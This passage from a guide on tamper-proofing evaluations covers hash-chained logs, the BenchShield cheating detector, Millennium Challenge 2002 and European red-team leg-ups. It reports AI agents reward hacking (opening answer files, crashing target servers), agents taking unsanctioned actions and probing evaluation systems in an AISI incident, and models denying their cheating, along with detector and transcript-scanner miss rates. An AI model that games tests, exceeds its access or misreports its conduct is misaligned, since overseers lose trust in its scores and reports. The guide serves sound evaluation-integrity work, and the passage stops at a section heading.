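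Schneier and Kelsey's method is for machines that lack such a connection and that an intruder might take over. The machine authenticates each log entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. A second, trusted machine knows the first key, so it can calculate all the later ones. An intruder who takes over at noon finds only the noon key, so he can forge entries from then on but not the morning's. He can delete the morning's entries, but the trusted machine will notice the gap when it next receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can only detect deletion, and that preventing it requires something physical, such as a disc that cannot be erased or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

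This method protects the log from an intruder but not from its owner, who could save the first key. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the log's operator may be dishonest from the beginning. The operator has to publish a signed summary of the log after each new entry. Outside auditors can then demand proof that the current log still contains everything covered by an earlier summary. An operator who has changed those earlier entries cannot produce that proof.

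The auditors also have to compare the summaries they receive, because otherwise the operator could show each of them a different log. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree so that these checks need little data. Their system sends 3 kilobytes to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million, whereas a simple chain might need 800 megabytes. The scheme still depends on somebody carrying out the audits and on at least one auditor being honest.

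Checking a log's integrity with a commercial cloud service can still require trusting the provider. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on audit trails for AI agents, gives the example of AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service. Trusting Amazon is fine unless it is a party to the dispute. If the dispute is about a developer's own evaluation, the developer should send the last hash to somebody outside the company, since another department might also want a good score.

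### Comparing at the end and starting again

When the run ends, the organiser should cut off the participants' access, save a copy of the disk, and only then recalculate the hashes. Some files are supposed to change, so the baseline has to specify where participants may write. A changed file anywhere else needs an explanation, though the cause may be routine, such as an automatic software update.

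A final comparison would miss a change if an agent altered a file, benefited from it and then restored the original, so the organiser also needs the log. Checking only at the start would not help much either, because exploits often come later. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt to exploit the test came 60% of the way through, after some legitimate work, and the median first success came at 76%.

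Before the next run, the organiser should start a new machine from the approved image and check its hashes. Cleaning up the old machine is riskier because a hidden file or a program that is still running is easy to overlook. Services shared between runs, such as the package store where OpenAI's agents left messages, also need resetting. None of the 419 exploit episodes depended on the lack of a fresh environment, but this is weak evidence that organisers can skip the reset, because most benchmarks already separate their runs to some degree.

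### What BenchShield detects, and its errors

BenchShield looks for problems before and during a run. Before a run, it reads the task's files for ways an agent could improperly influence the score. Zheng and colleagues compared it with BenchJack, an auditing tool built by Wang, Li and colleagues, on exploits that people had already identified. Over five attempts combined, BenchShield found every link in 77–100% of the exploits, depending on the benchmark, and BenchJack did so in 23–94%. A single BenchShield attempt found 66–95% on average. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to BenchJack, because the team turned off its exploit-writing stage and translated its findings into BenchShield's categories.

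During a run, BenchShield combines the agent's recorded actions with infrastructure records that show which files reached the grader and where the score came from. AI models review anything that requires interpretation, but they cannot change those records. The tool then gives one of four verdicts: the run passed the checks, the task was exploitable but the agent did not exploit it, the agent used or attempted a forbidden route, or the evidence was insufficient.

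Zheng and colleagues tested these verdicts on 144 runs whose correct verdict they knew:

| Type of run | Number | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run, reference solution | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest run on an exploitable task | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The reported accuracy of 96% covers only the 126 runs that received a verdict, of which 121 were judged correctly. If the 18 runs without a verdict count as failures, accuracy falls to 84%. The tool missed two exploits, and it classed both as honest runs on exploitable tasks, not as clean runs. It also wrongly classed 3 of the 50 honest runs on exploitable tasks as exploits, so a person should review any exploit verdict before anyone acts on it. The exploits were replays of known ones, and an agent trying to avoid this tool might escape detection more often.

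An AI model judging whether runs contained exploits was right 36% of the time when it saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the final result. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a transcript alone does not contain enough information. But lack of information does not fully explain the result, since guessing should produce each kind of error about half the time. The model missed 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, so its instructions or the choice of difficult cases may also have contributed to the errors. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming tasks, AI judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, so the 36% is a poor guide to how well such judges work in general.

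BenchShield also requires tasks to run on a particular evaluation platform, BenchFlow. The full set of checks cost $5–10 per run, and the checks that do not need an AI model took under two minutes. The tool can miss some low-level network connections.

### What the 69% is a share of

Zheng and colleagues report studying more than 31,000 public agent runs and finding reward hacking in 69% of "adjudicated" runs. The 69% is 314 of the 456 runs that they selected and labelled, with three people reviewing each one, and not a share of all 31,000.

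The 456 are not a random sample either. SkillsBench and ClawsBench together supplied 31,482 runs but account for only 73 of the 456. The other 383 came from checks that Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran on new tasks. Terminal-Bench describes "cheating agent" runs as part of its review of every task, and Zheng and colleagues state that their collection includes deliberately elicited exploits. Runs in which agents were told to cheat can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat unprompted.

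The reviewers labelled 62 of the 31,482 runs from the other two benchmarks (0.2%) as reward hacking. This is no better an estimate of the true rate, because they did not review the rest. The labels also include failed attempts, so even within the 456 runs, 69% is not the share of wrong scores. An organiser can use the collection to study how agents exploit tests and to try out detectors, but not to estimate q, the share of altered runs.

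### What "guarantee" can mean

A guarantee may be a proof about a simplified model. Zheng and colleagues used a program to explore their model of the boundary and confirm that safe configurations never broke the first six conditions. They state that this does not test the real containers. In the model, for instance, a permitted file is a single object, but an agent can hide something harmful inside a real file.

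"Guarantee" may also describe something that worked in every trial. With both locks on, the attack script in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment failed all 120 times with each model. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 3%. But this limit applies only to the attacks in the script, and a different attack might succeed every time.

The most useful guarantee for readers of a result states the conditions it depends on. For example, if the hash function is secure and an independent party received the last hash at 2 p.m., nobody has since changed the entries that hash covers. The organiser can publish these conditions next to the score so that readers can judge whether they hold.

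An administrator who controls both the system and the log can still make false entries from the start, and the outside copy of the hash will only prove that those entries have not changed. The outside copy does make lying harder, because the administrator has to invent the entries before knowing how the run will end. The administrator could also run the test ten times and send out only the best log, so the outside party should be notified of every run before it starts. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running, can reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust.

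No technical control detects information that people pass on by word of mouth, so the organiser still has to limit who knows the plan.

| Control | What it proves | What it assumes | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned definition | What the organiser meant to build, and what changed between versions | The definition fixes every version, and outside services stay the same | Whether the approved design is any good |
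| Hashes of files and images | The files matched the approved ones when somebody checked | The hash function is secure, and the tested team cannot edit the list or the checking program | Changes in memory; flaws in the approved files |
| Separate grader and answers | The agent could not edit the grader or read answers through the routes that are closed | The isolation software works, and the submitted files cannot take over the grader | Whether the agent copied its work from elsewhere; whether the grader measures the right thing |
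| Least access | The participant's account lacked the permissions that the organiser withheld | No other service can act on the participant's behalf | Misuse of the access that the task does need |
| Network test | The routes that the organiser tried were closed at that time | The test used the participant's account and the same settings as the run | Routes nobody tried; unknown flaws in permitted services |
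| Hash-chained log with the last hash held elsewhere | Nobody changed the covered entries after the hash left the system | The outside holder is independent and somebody compares the hashes | Whether an administrator entered false information; events that nobody logged |
| Final comparison | Only the permitted files differed at the end | The organiser copied the disk before anybody cleaned it up | Changes that somebody made and then undid |
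| Reset between runs | The next run started from the approved files | The organiser also reset the shared services | What participants remember or have heard from others |

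## Changing a scenario while the exercise runs

An exercise that starts as the baseline describes can still depart from it, because the control team can change the scenario while it runs. The team may need to prevent someone from being hurt or stop an attack from damaging a live system. It may also need to limit costs, which rise with each extra day, or move a stalled scenario forward. For instance, if the attackers can't get past the first defense, the later ones go untested. Some exercises also include live events that must happen on schedule, because an aircraft or hospital ward is available only on a particular day.

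A test becomes a demonstration when the organisers decide the result it was meant to find out. Suppose a controller delays a fire drill by an hour because a lift has broken down. The drill still tests whether the staff can get out in time. If he then tells the wardens to report the building empty after four minutes, the drill may be good practice, but the reported time no longer shows how long the staff took to leave. So before making a change, the control team can ask whether participants could still either succeed or fail after it. The answer is often unclear for a single change, and changes add up, so a test can become a demonstration without anybody choosing that.

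### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-documented case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that the US Joint Forces Command held from 24 July to 15 August 2002. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives its cost as $250 million. The game involved 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites. Congress had required it to combine live troops with simulation.

The game was set in 2007. Blue, a US force with a staff of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, faced Red, a team of 90 that represented a rogue general in a country on the Persian Gulf. Retired Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper commanded Red. The command wanted to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations and two supporting ideas. "Effects-based operations" meant using diplomacy, information and economic pressure as well as force to change what an enemy does. "Operational net assessment"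 meant analysing the enemy's whole society as a system and keeping the results in a database. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, promised beforehand that Red would have free play and could win.

Van Riper wrote down his objections in a memo on 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. The Pentagon kept the memo secret until 2024, when it released a partly redacted copy. The release came eleven years after the request and involved reviews by five agencies, according to National Security Archive (2024).

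Early in the game, Blue sent Red an ultimatum and Red struck first. It fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, and sent speedboats loaded with explosives. Zenko reports that 19 US ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes.

The control team did not accept that result. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, says a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had judged the damage to each ship. The control team ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to the memo, the team based this figure on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. The usual account that the organisers refloated the fleet is roughly right, although four ships stayed sunk. From then on, the official losses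 reflected what the next event required rather than what the attack had done. Van Riper adds that the gap between the models' results and the control team's rulings lasted throughout the exercise and also affected air and land forces.

### The night rules and the orders to Red

From the start, the control team had declared the hours from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. "non-experimental", because Blue didn't have enough staff to run the simulation around the clock. During those hours, Red could start a significant attack only in response to Blue.

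The control team then changed the night rules twice in two days. A message at 5:17 p.m. on 28 July barred Red's ships from moving at night and its land forces from starting major combat. Another at 3:40 a.m. on 29 July, apparently in the middle of a night shift, let both sides move but allowed only Blue to start land combat. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, but the memo is the better source because Van Riper copied the messages into it.

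Also on 29 July, the exercise director began giving orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Blue had not weakened Red enough to begin its landings, but real paratroopers and marines were scheduled to land. The control team therefore told Red which air-defence units should switch on their radars and let Blue strike them. If any survived, the control team would turn them off in the model. It also adjusted the number of Red troops at the objectives to set the ratio of forces. Van Riper stepped down as commander and stayed as an adviser.

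If he is right that Blue faced no independent opponent after that, then Blue faced one only during the day shift on the first five of the exercise's 23 days.

Later interventions went further. On 5 August Blue's planners found they could not gather enough force to take four defended islands, so the control team had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Van Riper lists three possible reasons why Blue was too weak: the designers had made Red too strong, Blue's net assessment had failed to show where to concentrate its forces, or the computer models had left Red with more troops than it should have had. Only the second would count against the concepts. By scripting the surrender, the control team lost a chance to find out which reason was correct.

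Blue also couldn't find Red's commander with its sensors. From 5 August the control team scripted his location every day, until Blue killed him in a planned raid on 9 August. A demonstration can also supply false evidence. Blue's commander cited another proposed raid as a success for the net assessment database, but the information for it had come straight from a cell in the control team. Staff later worked backwards to connect that information to the database.

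### How Van Riper rated each constraint

Other organisers can copy Van Riper's method, which is more useful than his anger. He read the six planning documents to find the exercise's purpose and settled on "assess", which appeared in three of them. He then described each constraint, usually with the control team's reason for it, and ended each entry with a bracketed note on how much the constraint would affect an assessment of the concepts. The table gives six of his entries.

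| Constraint | Control team's reason | Effect on the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Blue joined a regional "partnership" after the opening brief had ruled out a coalition | A partnership is not a coalition | Minor |
| The night rules changed on 28 and 29 July | None recorded | Minimal, if nobody uses the night results |
| Red's troops surrendered two islands | To narrow Blue's planning to the other two | Moderate by itself |
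| Red could not shoot down two Blue aircraft during the deployment | For one of them, the computer handling the deployment schedule could not stop or change its run | Moderate to significant |
| Red could not start major attacks at night | Too few Blue staff | Significant |
| The exercise director gave Red its orders from 29 July | Blue had not yet created the conditions for its landings | Very significant |

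The ratings concern the effect on the conclusions, not whether Red was treated fairly. The changes to the night rules look outrageous, and he thought they favoured Blue, but he rated their effect as minimal because analysts could ignore what happened at night. He gave a higher rating to the original night limit, which seems like a routine staffing matter. He rated the effect of the islands' surrender as moderate, but the cumulative effect of this and similar scripted interventions as "very significant".

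Van Riper calls his ratings subjective and does not define the levels, so another person might have put "moderate" where he put "significant". He was also far from neutral. Zenko describes him as a prominent sceptic of the ideas under test, who had complained about the previous year's game and wanted to win outright. The access-and-incentive list for this exercise would therefore include him as someone who gained from a bad result for Blue. But he recorded facts that weakened his own case and quoted dated messages that others could check. A second rater from the control team, working separately, would have made the ratings much more reliable.

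Some of Van Riper's entries concern the exercise's starting conditions rather than changes to them. The exercise gave Blue weapons that the US military did not expect to have by 2007, and Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned by then. He advised against drawing any conclusions from Blue's success against ballistic missiles. Even a perfect record of changes would not have revealed this problem, because it was there from the start.

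### The commanders' case

Kernan answered the criticism in a press briefing on 17 September 2002 (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He argued mainly that Millennium Challenge was an experiment, built around an exercise so that the troops would get some training. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the services needed them for real operations. If Blue had lost its fleet, or had waited for the weather to clear a chemical attack, the landings would not have taken place. Kernan thought Van Riper had looked only at Red's side of the exercise and had not known about some of these limits.

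This is a good defence of holding the landings, but a much weaker one of using what followed to assess the concepts. Thousands of people had interrupted their normal training for the landings, and Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, quotes Zenko's view that the live exercises could not have gone ahead realistically without the fleet. But the command could have closed the scored part on 29 July, recorded the results so far, and still held the landings, treating everything after that date as training. Kernan himself said he would rather test concepts in simulation, where the organisers can stop, reset and try again.

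The reasons given for refusing a chemical attack show why it matters to record reasons at the time. In the memo, the exercise director's reason on 29 July was that such an attack did not fit the character of Red's commander. On 1 August the reason was that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. At the press briefing, Kernan cited a lack of time. All three reasons may be true, but nobody can now tell which was decisive.

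Kernan's point about the ships was stronger. Faults in the simulation made Red's attack look more effective than it should have. The live ships had to keep to fixed sea lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so the virtual fleet sat within sight of the shore when it would normally have been over the horizon. The simulated ships' self-defence systems kept attacking commercial traffic, so the staff switched that part of the model off. Kernan said this might explain the losses to cruise missiles, but he had not had a chance to look into it.

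The memo covers a third fault, in which Blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles that Red launched from aircraft. The naval expert adjusted for it by removing every hit from an air-launched missile, which was generous to Blue. His count of lost ships fell by one, the cruiser *Antietam*, so the fault overstated Red's success only slightly. The adjustment doesn't address the ships' positions or their disabled defences, and nobody seems to have rerun the attack with those corrected.

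Kernan insisted at the briefing that his command had not decided the outcome in advance. But Zenko quotes U.S. Joint Forces Command's own 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, which the command did not release for ten years, as conceding that "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory. The report also accepts that early rule changes may have given Blue an advantage. Its summary nevertheless calls the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the concepts so far.

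Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations and the net assessment both needed more work. Zenko's statement that officials described every major concept as validated is therefore too broad to include Kernan, at least by September.

The two accounts support different claims, and they conflict less than the argument between the generals suggests.

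| Claim | How well the exercise supports it |
|---|---|
| Blue's commanders did not expect Red to strike first | Well. Both sides agree that the attack surprised Blue, and this does not depend on how many missiles hit |
| A real carrier group would have lost 19 ships | Poorly. The ships were too close to shore and lacked some of their defences |
| The new concepts would let Blue defeat an enemy that thinks for itself | Hardly at all. Blue lost the main battle under free play, and the control team directed Red afterwards |
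| A commander can plan and run an operation from an aircraft | Fairly well. Kernan reported contact with more than 400 planners and a break of about 15 minutes, and scripting Red did not affect the radio links |
| The troops practised landing together | Well, as training. It does not show that they could have landed against resistance |

War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, co-written by a member of the 2002 red team, presents the exercise as an example of how not to run a war game. Bell, the Blue commander who lost his fleet, told Zenko that everybody had learned from the defeat, and he later helped set up at least 20 red teams. He seems to have learned most from the part of the exercise that the control team overruled.

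### Leg-ups in European cyber tests

Covert cyber tests of European banks face similar pressure, because a stuck red team can waste most of the few months it has. The rules therefore allow leg-ups, which are logged help that gets the attackers to the next stage. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) allows a leg-up only when the red team cannot advance on its own and there is no other reasonable alternative. Lack of time counts as a reason, since a real attacker might spend a year or more on the same attack.

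The control team supplies the leg-up. mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a guide from a company that carries out these tests, adds that the authority overseeing the test must approve each one. The red team explains why it is stuck, how a real attacker could have got the same thing, and what the bank would learn. These rules are sensible, but mnemonic has a commercial interest in finishing its scenarios, so it may ask for help more readily than an outsider would like.

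It ranks leg-ups by size and prefers the smallest that will work. Information, such as the address of a target system, comes first, followed by help with a task and then direct access to a system or account. Each planned leg-up has a condition that the red team must meet before receiving it, such as searching for a full week without success. The condition limits the control team's discretion, because it doesn't have to decide during an attack whether the red team is stuck enough to need help. It also gives the blue team a fair chance to notice the search.

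How the control team helps also matters. In one test, the red team had taken over a server and was waiting for a particular administrator to log in, so that it could steal the digital ticket that proved his identity. Because waiting would have taken too long, the control team had another administrator with exactly the same permissions log in. The red team still had to steal the ticket, which left the same traces as a real theft. If the control team had handed over a password instead, the blue team would have had less to detect.

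mnemonic rules out switching off security controls or giving the red team direct access to the flags. These two limits explain most of the difference from Millennium Challenge. A leg-up moves the attackers to a later stage, and then the defenders can still win or lose there. In 2002 the control team instead told one side to expose its defences and held its fire for it.

The red team has to list every leg-up in its report, and the ECB also wants them in the report's summary for senior management. This is a good rule, because a director who reads only the summary could otherwise believe the attackers broke in without help.

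### When joint testing replaces covert testing

Sometimes a leg-up can't help because the trouble is on the defenders' side. The blue team may have discovered the test, or may be about to shut down a payment system to stop an attack that isn't real. In such cases the two teams can work together for part of the test, which the ECB calls limited purple teaming. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) treats this as a last resort and sets several conditions:

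- The circumstances must be exceptional, with a risk to data, equipment or important services.
- The control team lead must have suspended the test, and there must be no other way to continue it.
- The control team must propose the joint testing with a specific scope, and the test manager must approve it beforehand.

Detection alone isn't enough reason to change a scenario. The control team should first consider a cover story, such as a routine local security test, or pause the attack until the blue team relaxes and then try a different technique. The ECB warns that red teams commonly waste such a pause by returning with the method the blue team already caught. If the blue team has discovered only one scenario, the others can stay covert.

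Joint testing comes in three forms, and the bank can measure different things in each. In "catch-and-release", the blue team reports each suspicious sign to the red team. If the red team confirms that it caused the sign, the blue team releases the blocked machine or account and the attack continues. The bank can still measure whether the defenders recognise an attack, but it learns little about how alert they are on an ordinary day, because they know an attack is happening. In a war game, the blue team also knows which flags the attackers want, so the bank measures how well the team defends a known target. In a joint proof of concept, the two teams show that a particular weakness is real, perhaps on a test system with dummy data. This can establish that an attack is possible, but not whether anybody would have stopped it.

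Time spent on joint testing can count towards the 12-week minimum for the attack phase. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid wasting a year's work, but two 12-week tests may then include very different amounts of covert testing. Comparing them requires the date each test switched to joint testing as well as its total length.

### A foothold the red team did not win

One of mnemonic's cases shows how to work out which findings remain valid after a large leg-up. The red team was imitating a group that breaks into internet-facing web servers and installs a web shell, a small program that lets an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Only a few servers were in scope, and after weeks of trying, the team had found no way in. It asked for information about file locations on the servers, but that didn't help either. The authority then agreed to let the control team install the web shell,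 and the red team used it to complete the scenario.

The failed attempts show that this team could not break into these servers in the time it had. This finding is useful but limited, because a group with more time or knowledge of a secret flaw might succeed. The leg-up came afterwards, so it doesn't affect this finding.

The red team's progress from the web shell onwards is also valid evidence, as long as the bank states that it shows how far an attacker can get if he already has a web shell on this server. The same condition applies to whether the blue team noticed the red team. mnemonic had built an unusually stealthy web shell, modelled on the tools of state-backed groups, so a blue team that missed it might still catch a cruder one.

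Because the control team placed the web shell, the bank can't conclude that an outsider could have carried out the whole attack. It also can't tell whether the blue team would have noticed a break-in, since none took place and placing a web shell leaves different traces from forcing a way in. The bank also can't treat the time from first attempt to final target as the time a real attack would take.

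The difference can be large. The chance that a whole attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(foothold) × P(success, given a foothold)

and a test with a leg-up gives evidence only about the last term. With invented numbers, if attackers get a foothold one time in ten and go on to reach the target eight times in ten, the whole attack succeeds 8% of the time. A manager who overlooks the leg-up might think it is 80%. A single test can't supply either number, of course, but the manager can make the same mistake in words.

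### The change record

Organisers can combine Van Riper's ratings with the European reporting rules in one short form, and fill it in whenever they change the exercise. The control team should complete the form before it knows how the change will turn out, and send it to the same outside log as the other records. The last line, on conclusions, takes the most thought and should name both the claims that the change weakens and those it doesn't affect. Someone from the tested side or the red team can add a separate rating later if telling them earlier would give away the plan.

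The record should also include requests that the control team refuses, because a refusal can affect the result as much as an approval. When the control team turned down Red's chemical attack, nothing in the simulation changed, but Blue no longer had to face one of Red's main weapons. The form would work equally well for recording a correction to a broken task in an AI evaluation.

The table shows the form completed for two of the changes described above. The gaps in the 2002 column show what a reader has to guess when nobody kept such a record.

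| Entry | What to write | Night rules, 2002 | Web shell in a bank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | When the change took effect, to the minute if possible | 29 July, 3:40 a.m. (time of the message) | After at least two weeks of failed attempts; the exact time, so that analysts can match it to the blue team's logs |
| Reason | Why the exercise could not go on as planned, and which smaller changes the control team tried | Too few staff for the original limit; none recorded for the new wording | No way in found in the time available; information alone had not helped |
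| Approver | A named person with authority over the exercise | Not clear from the memo | The authority overseeing the test |
| What changed | The old rule or state and the new one | Both sides may now move at night; on land, only Blue may start a fight | The control team installs a web shell on a server in scope |
| Who was told | Everyone who learned of it, and when | Red's staff; the memo does not establish what Blue knew | The red team, the control team and the authority, but not the blue team |
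| Conclusions affected | Claims that are now weaker, and claims that still stand | Exclude fighting at night; daytime results unaffected by this change | No claim that an outsider could get in unaided; findings from the foothold onwards stand, with that condition |

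## Finding out whether the environment was altered and deciding which results survive

A change record covers only the changes that somebody reported. After the exercise, the organiser has to look for unreported changes and decide what to do with any results they may have affected. The table ranks six checks by how firmly a positive finding shows that something went wrong. The ranking is a rule of thumb based on how much interpretation each check needs. For example, two file hashes either match or differ, but a strange score can have many causes.

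| Check | Example of a positive finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparison with the baseline | A file, roster or sensor setting differs from the approved one | Leaks; changes that somebody reversed in time |
| 2. Reconstruction from instruments and logs | Equipment data show that a guard's laser gear was off for ten minutes | Anything the instruments did not record |
| 3. Matching the two sides' timelines | The defenders blocked an account before the attackers had used it | Changes that neither side noticed or admitted |
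| 4. Review of runs | A transcript shows an agent opening the answer file | Runs nobody read; tricks the reviewers did not recognise |
| 5. Repeat by other people | A second team gets a much lower score | Flaws that both environments share |
| 6. Result that contradicts prediction | Guards win an attack they should have lost | Alterations that produce a believable score |

Inquiries often start with the weaker checks at the bottom of the table, because anyone can notice a strange score. By then, the evidence needed for the stronger checks may be gone. The organiser should save rosters, equipment data, logs and disk copies after every exercise, even if the result looks normal.

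### Instruments and timelines

Instruments outside the test environment are especially useful because participants can't easily change what they record. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In another case, a faulty set-up made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. That attempt also set off a security alert.

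Participants' own accounts are much weaker evidence. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had tried to cheat did not reliably admit it when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, but an organiser who relied on their answers would still have missed many attempts.

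When an exercise has two sides, the organiser can compare their records. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) has the bank's defenders, the blue team, place their own actions next to each step in the red team's report. They search their logs for the steps they missed and list any changes they made to firewalls or detection rules. Suppose the red team reports that a stolen password stopped working at 3 p.m. If the blue team reset it at 2:50 after an alarm, the defence worked, but if somebody reset it without an alarm or a ticket, that person may have known about the test.

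The blue team also lists files the red team left behind and notes whether the red team had disclosed each one. An undisclosed file suggests the red team's record is incomplete. The blue team may reject the red team's findings, but it has to justify doing so and discuss it when the two sides replay the attack.

The ECB designed this procedure mainly to help banks learn. One weakness of using it to check for alterations is that the defenders see at least a draft of the attackers' report before they write their own, so they can fit their account to it, deliberately or not. An organiser who suspects a leak should copy the defenders' tickets and logs before giving them the draft.

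### How many runs to review

An AI evaluation may produce more runs than anybody can read. If a share q of the runs is altered, and reviewers recognise a share s of the altered runs they read, the chance that n randomly chosen runs reveal nothing is

P(nothing found) = (1 − qs)ⁿ

If 5% of the runs are altered, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered run. If the reviewers catch only 70% of alterations, they have to read 85 runs for the same chance of finding one. The table gives the numbers for other shares of altered runs.

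| Share of runs altered | Runs to review if reviewers miss nothing | Runs to review if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 20 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning. To rule out a problem rate of 5% or more, it recommends checking about 75 runs with human reviewers who catch 80% of problems, or about 120 with an AI scanner that catches half.

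A clean sample only sets an upper limit on the share of runs that were altered. If 2% of the runs were altered, a sample of 59 would contain no altered runs about 30% of the time. This calculation assumes that alterations are independent. If one faulty machine spoiled a whole afternoon's runs, a sample from the morning would miss them all. The organiser should therefore sample runs from every machine and every day.

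Successful cheating can be rare enough that spot checks will usually miss it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a search of past logs at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In at least 0.1% of logs from one coding benchmark, models had solved the task by finding a newer version of the code. In at least 4.8% of logs from a cyber benchmark, they had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specified weakness. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 59 runs has about a 6% chance of including a case. Attempts are more common than successes. AISI caught GPT-5.4 trying to cheat in 14.1% of its cyber runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

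### What AI reviewers catch

Evaluators use AI models to read every transcript. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three AI reviewers examine each run and rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are that the model cheated. CAISI counts a run as a detection if their average rating is at least 5. It also gives the reviewers the intended solution because, without it, they often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating.

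Mohl and colleagues measured how well such reviewers agree with people. In runs where the agent could reach the answers, a scanner built on GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the violations that people had confirmed (95% interval, 58% to 84%) and flagged 16% of the clean runs. The same scanner built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% of the violations but flagged 5% of the clean runs. Counting a flag from either scanner raised the catch rate to 75% and the false alarm rate to 20%.

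False alarms matter most when violations are rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs are altered, the GPT-5.4 scanner would flag 35 of them and 152 clean ones, so fewer than one in five flagged runs would actually be altered. A person has to read the flagged runs before anyone changes a score.

Somebody should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many altered runs the scanner missed. Suppose the scanner flags 100 of 1,000 runs. People read 25 of the flagged runs and find 10 altered, then read 25 of the other 900 and find one. Each sampled flagged run represents four runs and each sampled unflagged run represents 36, so the estimate is 40 + 36 = 76 altered runs, or 7.6%. Nearly half of that estimate depends on a single run, so the organiser would be wise to read more unflagged runs.

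Even the human labels are uncertain, because long transcripts are hard to follow and reviewers need to know what the task's designers intended. A scanner that reads only transcripts can't find a fault that never appears in them, such as an error in the scoring program.

### Repeating the exercise with other people

If a second team builds the environment from the written definition and gets a much lower score, something was probably different the first time, though the gap may be luck. Suppose the first team's agent succeeds in 26 of 40 runs and the second team's in 18 of 40. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. With 400 runs each and the same success rates, it would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

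Two matching scores don't prove that the environment was intact, because both teams may have used the same faulty files. Human participants also learn from the first exercise, so guards who have already seen an attack will be better prepared for the second, or at least less surprised by it. Live exercises are expensive, so an organiser can rarely repeat one often enough to tell the effect of an alteration from chance.

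The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has normally staged two mock attacks in each inspection of a commercial nuclear plant. According to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the NRC plans to switch after 2028 to observing one exercise that the site conducts itself. That will save effort, but it leaves only one exercise and gives the site more influence over it.

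### When guards win an attack they should have lost

Comparing results with predictions is the weakest of the six checks, although a mismatch prompted the inquiry at Y-12. An example with invented numbers shows why. Guards face two hard scenarios, and a simulation gives them a 10% chance of winning each. A tip-off would raise their chance to 80% for each. Before the exercise, the organiser puts the chance of a tip-off at 5%, and the guards then win both scenarios.

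In 10,000 such exercises, somebody would tip off the guards in 500. Tipped-off guards would win both attacks 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), or in 320 exercises. In the other 9,500, the guards would win both 1% of the time, or in 95. So 320 of the 415 exercises with two wins would involve a tip-off, and an organiser who sees two wins should raise the estimated probability of a tip-off from 5% to about 77%.

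This calculation assumes that the simulation was certainly right. If there is instead a 20% chance that it was wrong and that the guards' real chance of winning without a tip-off was 60% in each scenario, the wins have three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Chance before the exercise | Chance of two wins | Chance after two wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody tipped off the guards | 5% | 64% | 30% |
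| No tip-off, and the simulation was wrong | 19% | 36% | 63% |
| No tip-off, and the simulation was right | 76% | 1% | 7% |

The chance of a tip-off falls to about 30%, and a faulty simulation becomes the most likely explanation. The answer also depends on the starting estimate. An organiser who started at 20%, perhaps because witnesses had described earlier tip-offs, would end up at about 67%.

A surprising result therefore justifies an inquiry but proves nothing by itself. The inquiry should examine the simulation as carefully as the guards, because its prediction of their performance may have been too low. Organisers should also check some exercises that went as expected. If they check only surprising wins, they will miss cases where the guards won as expected but would have lost without a tip-off.

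### Void, drop, report a range or rerun

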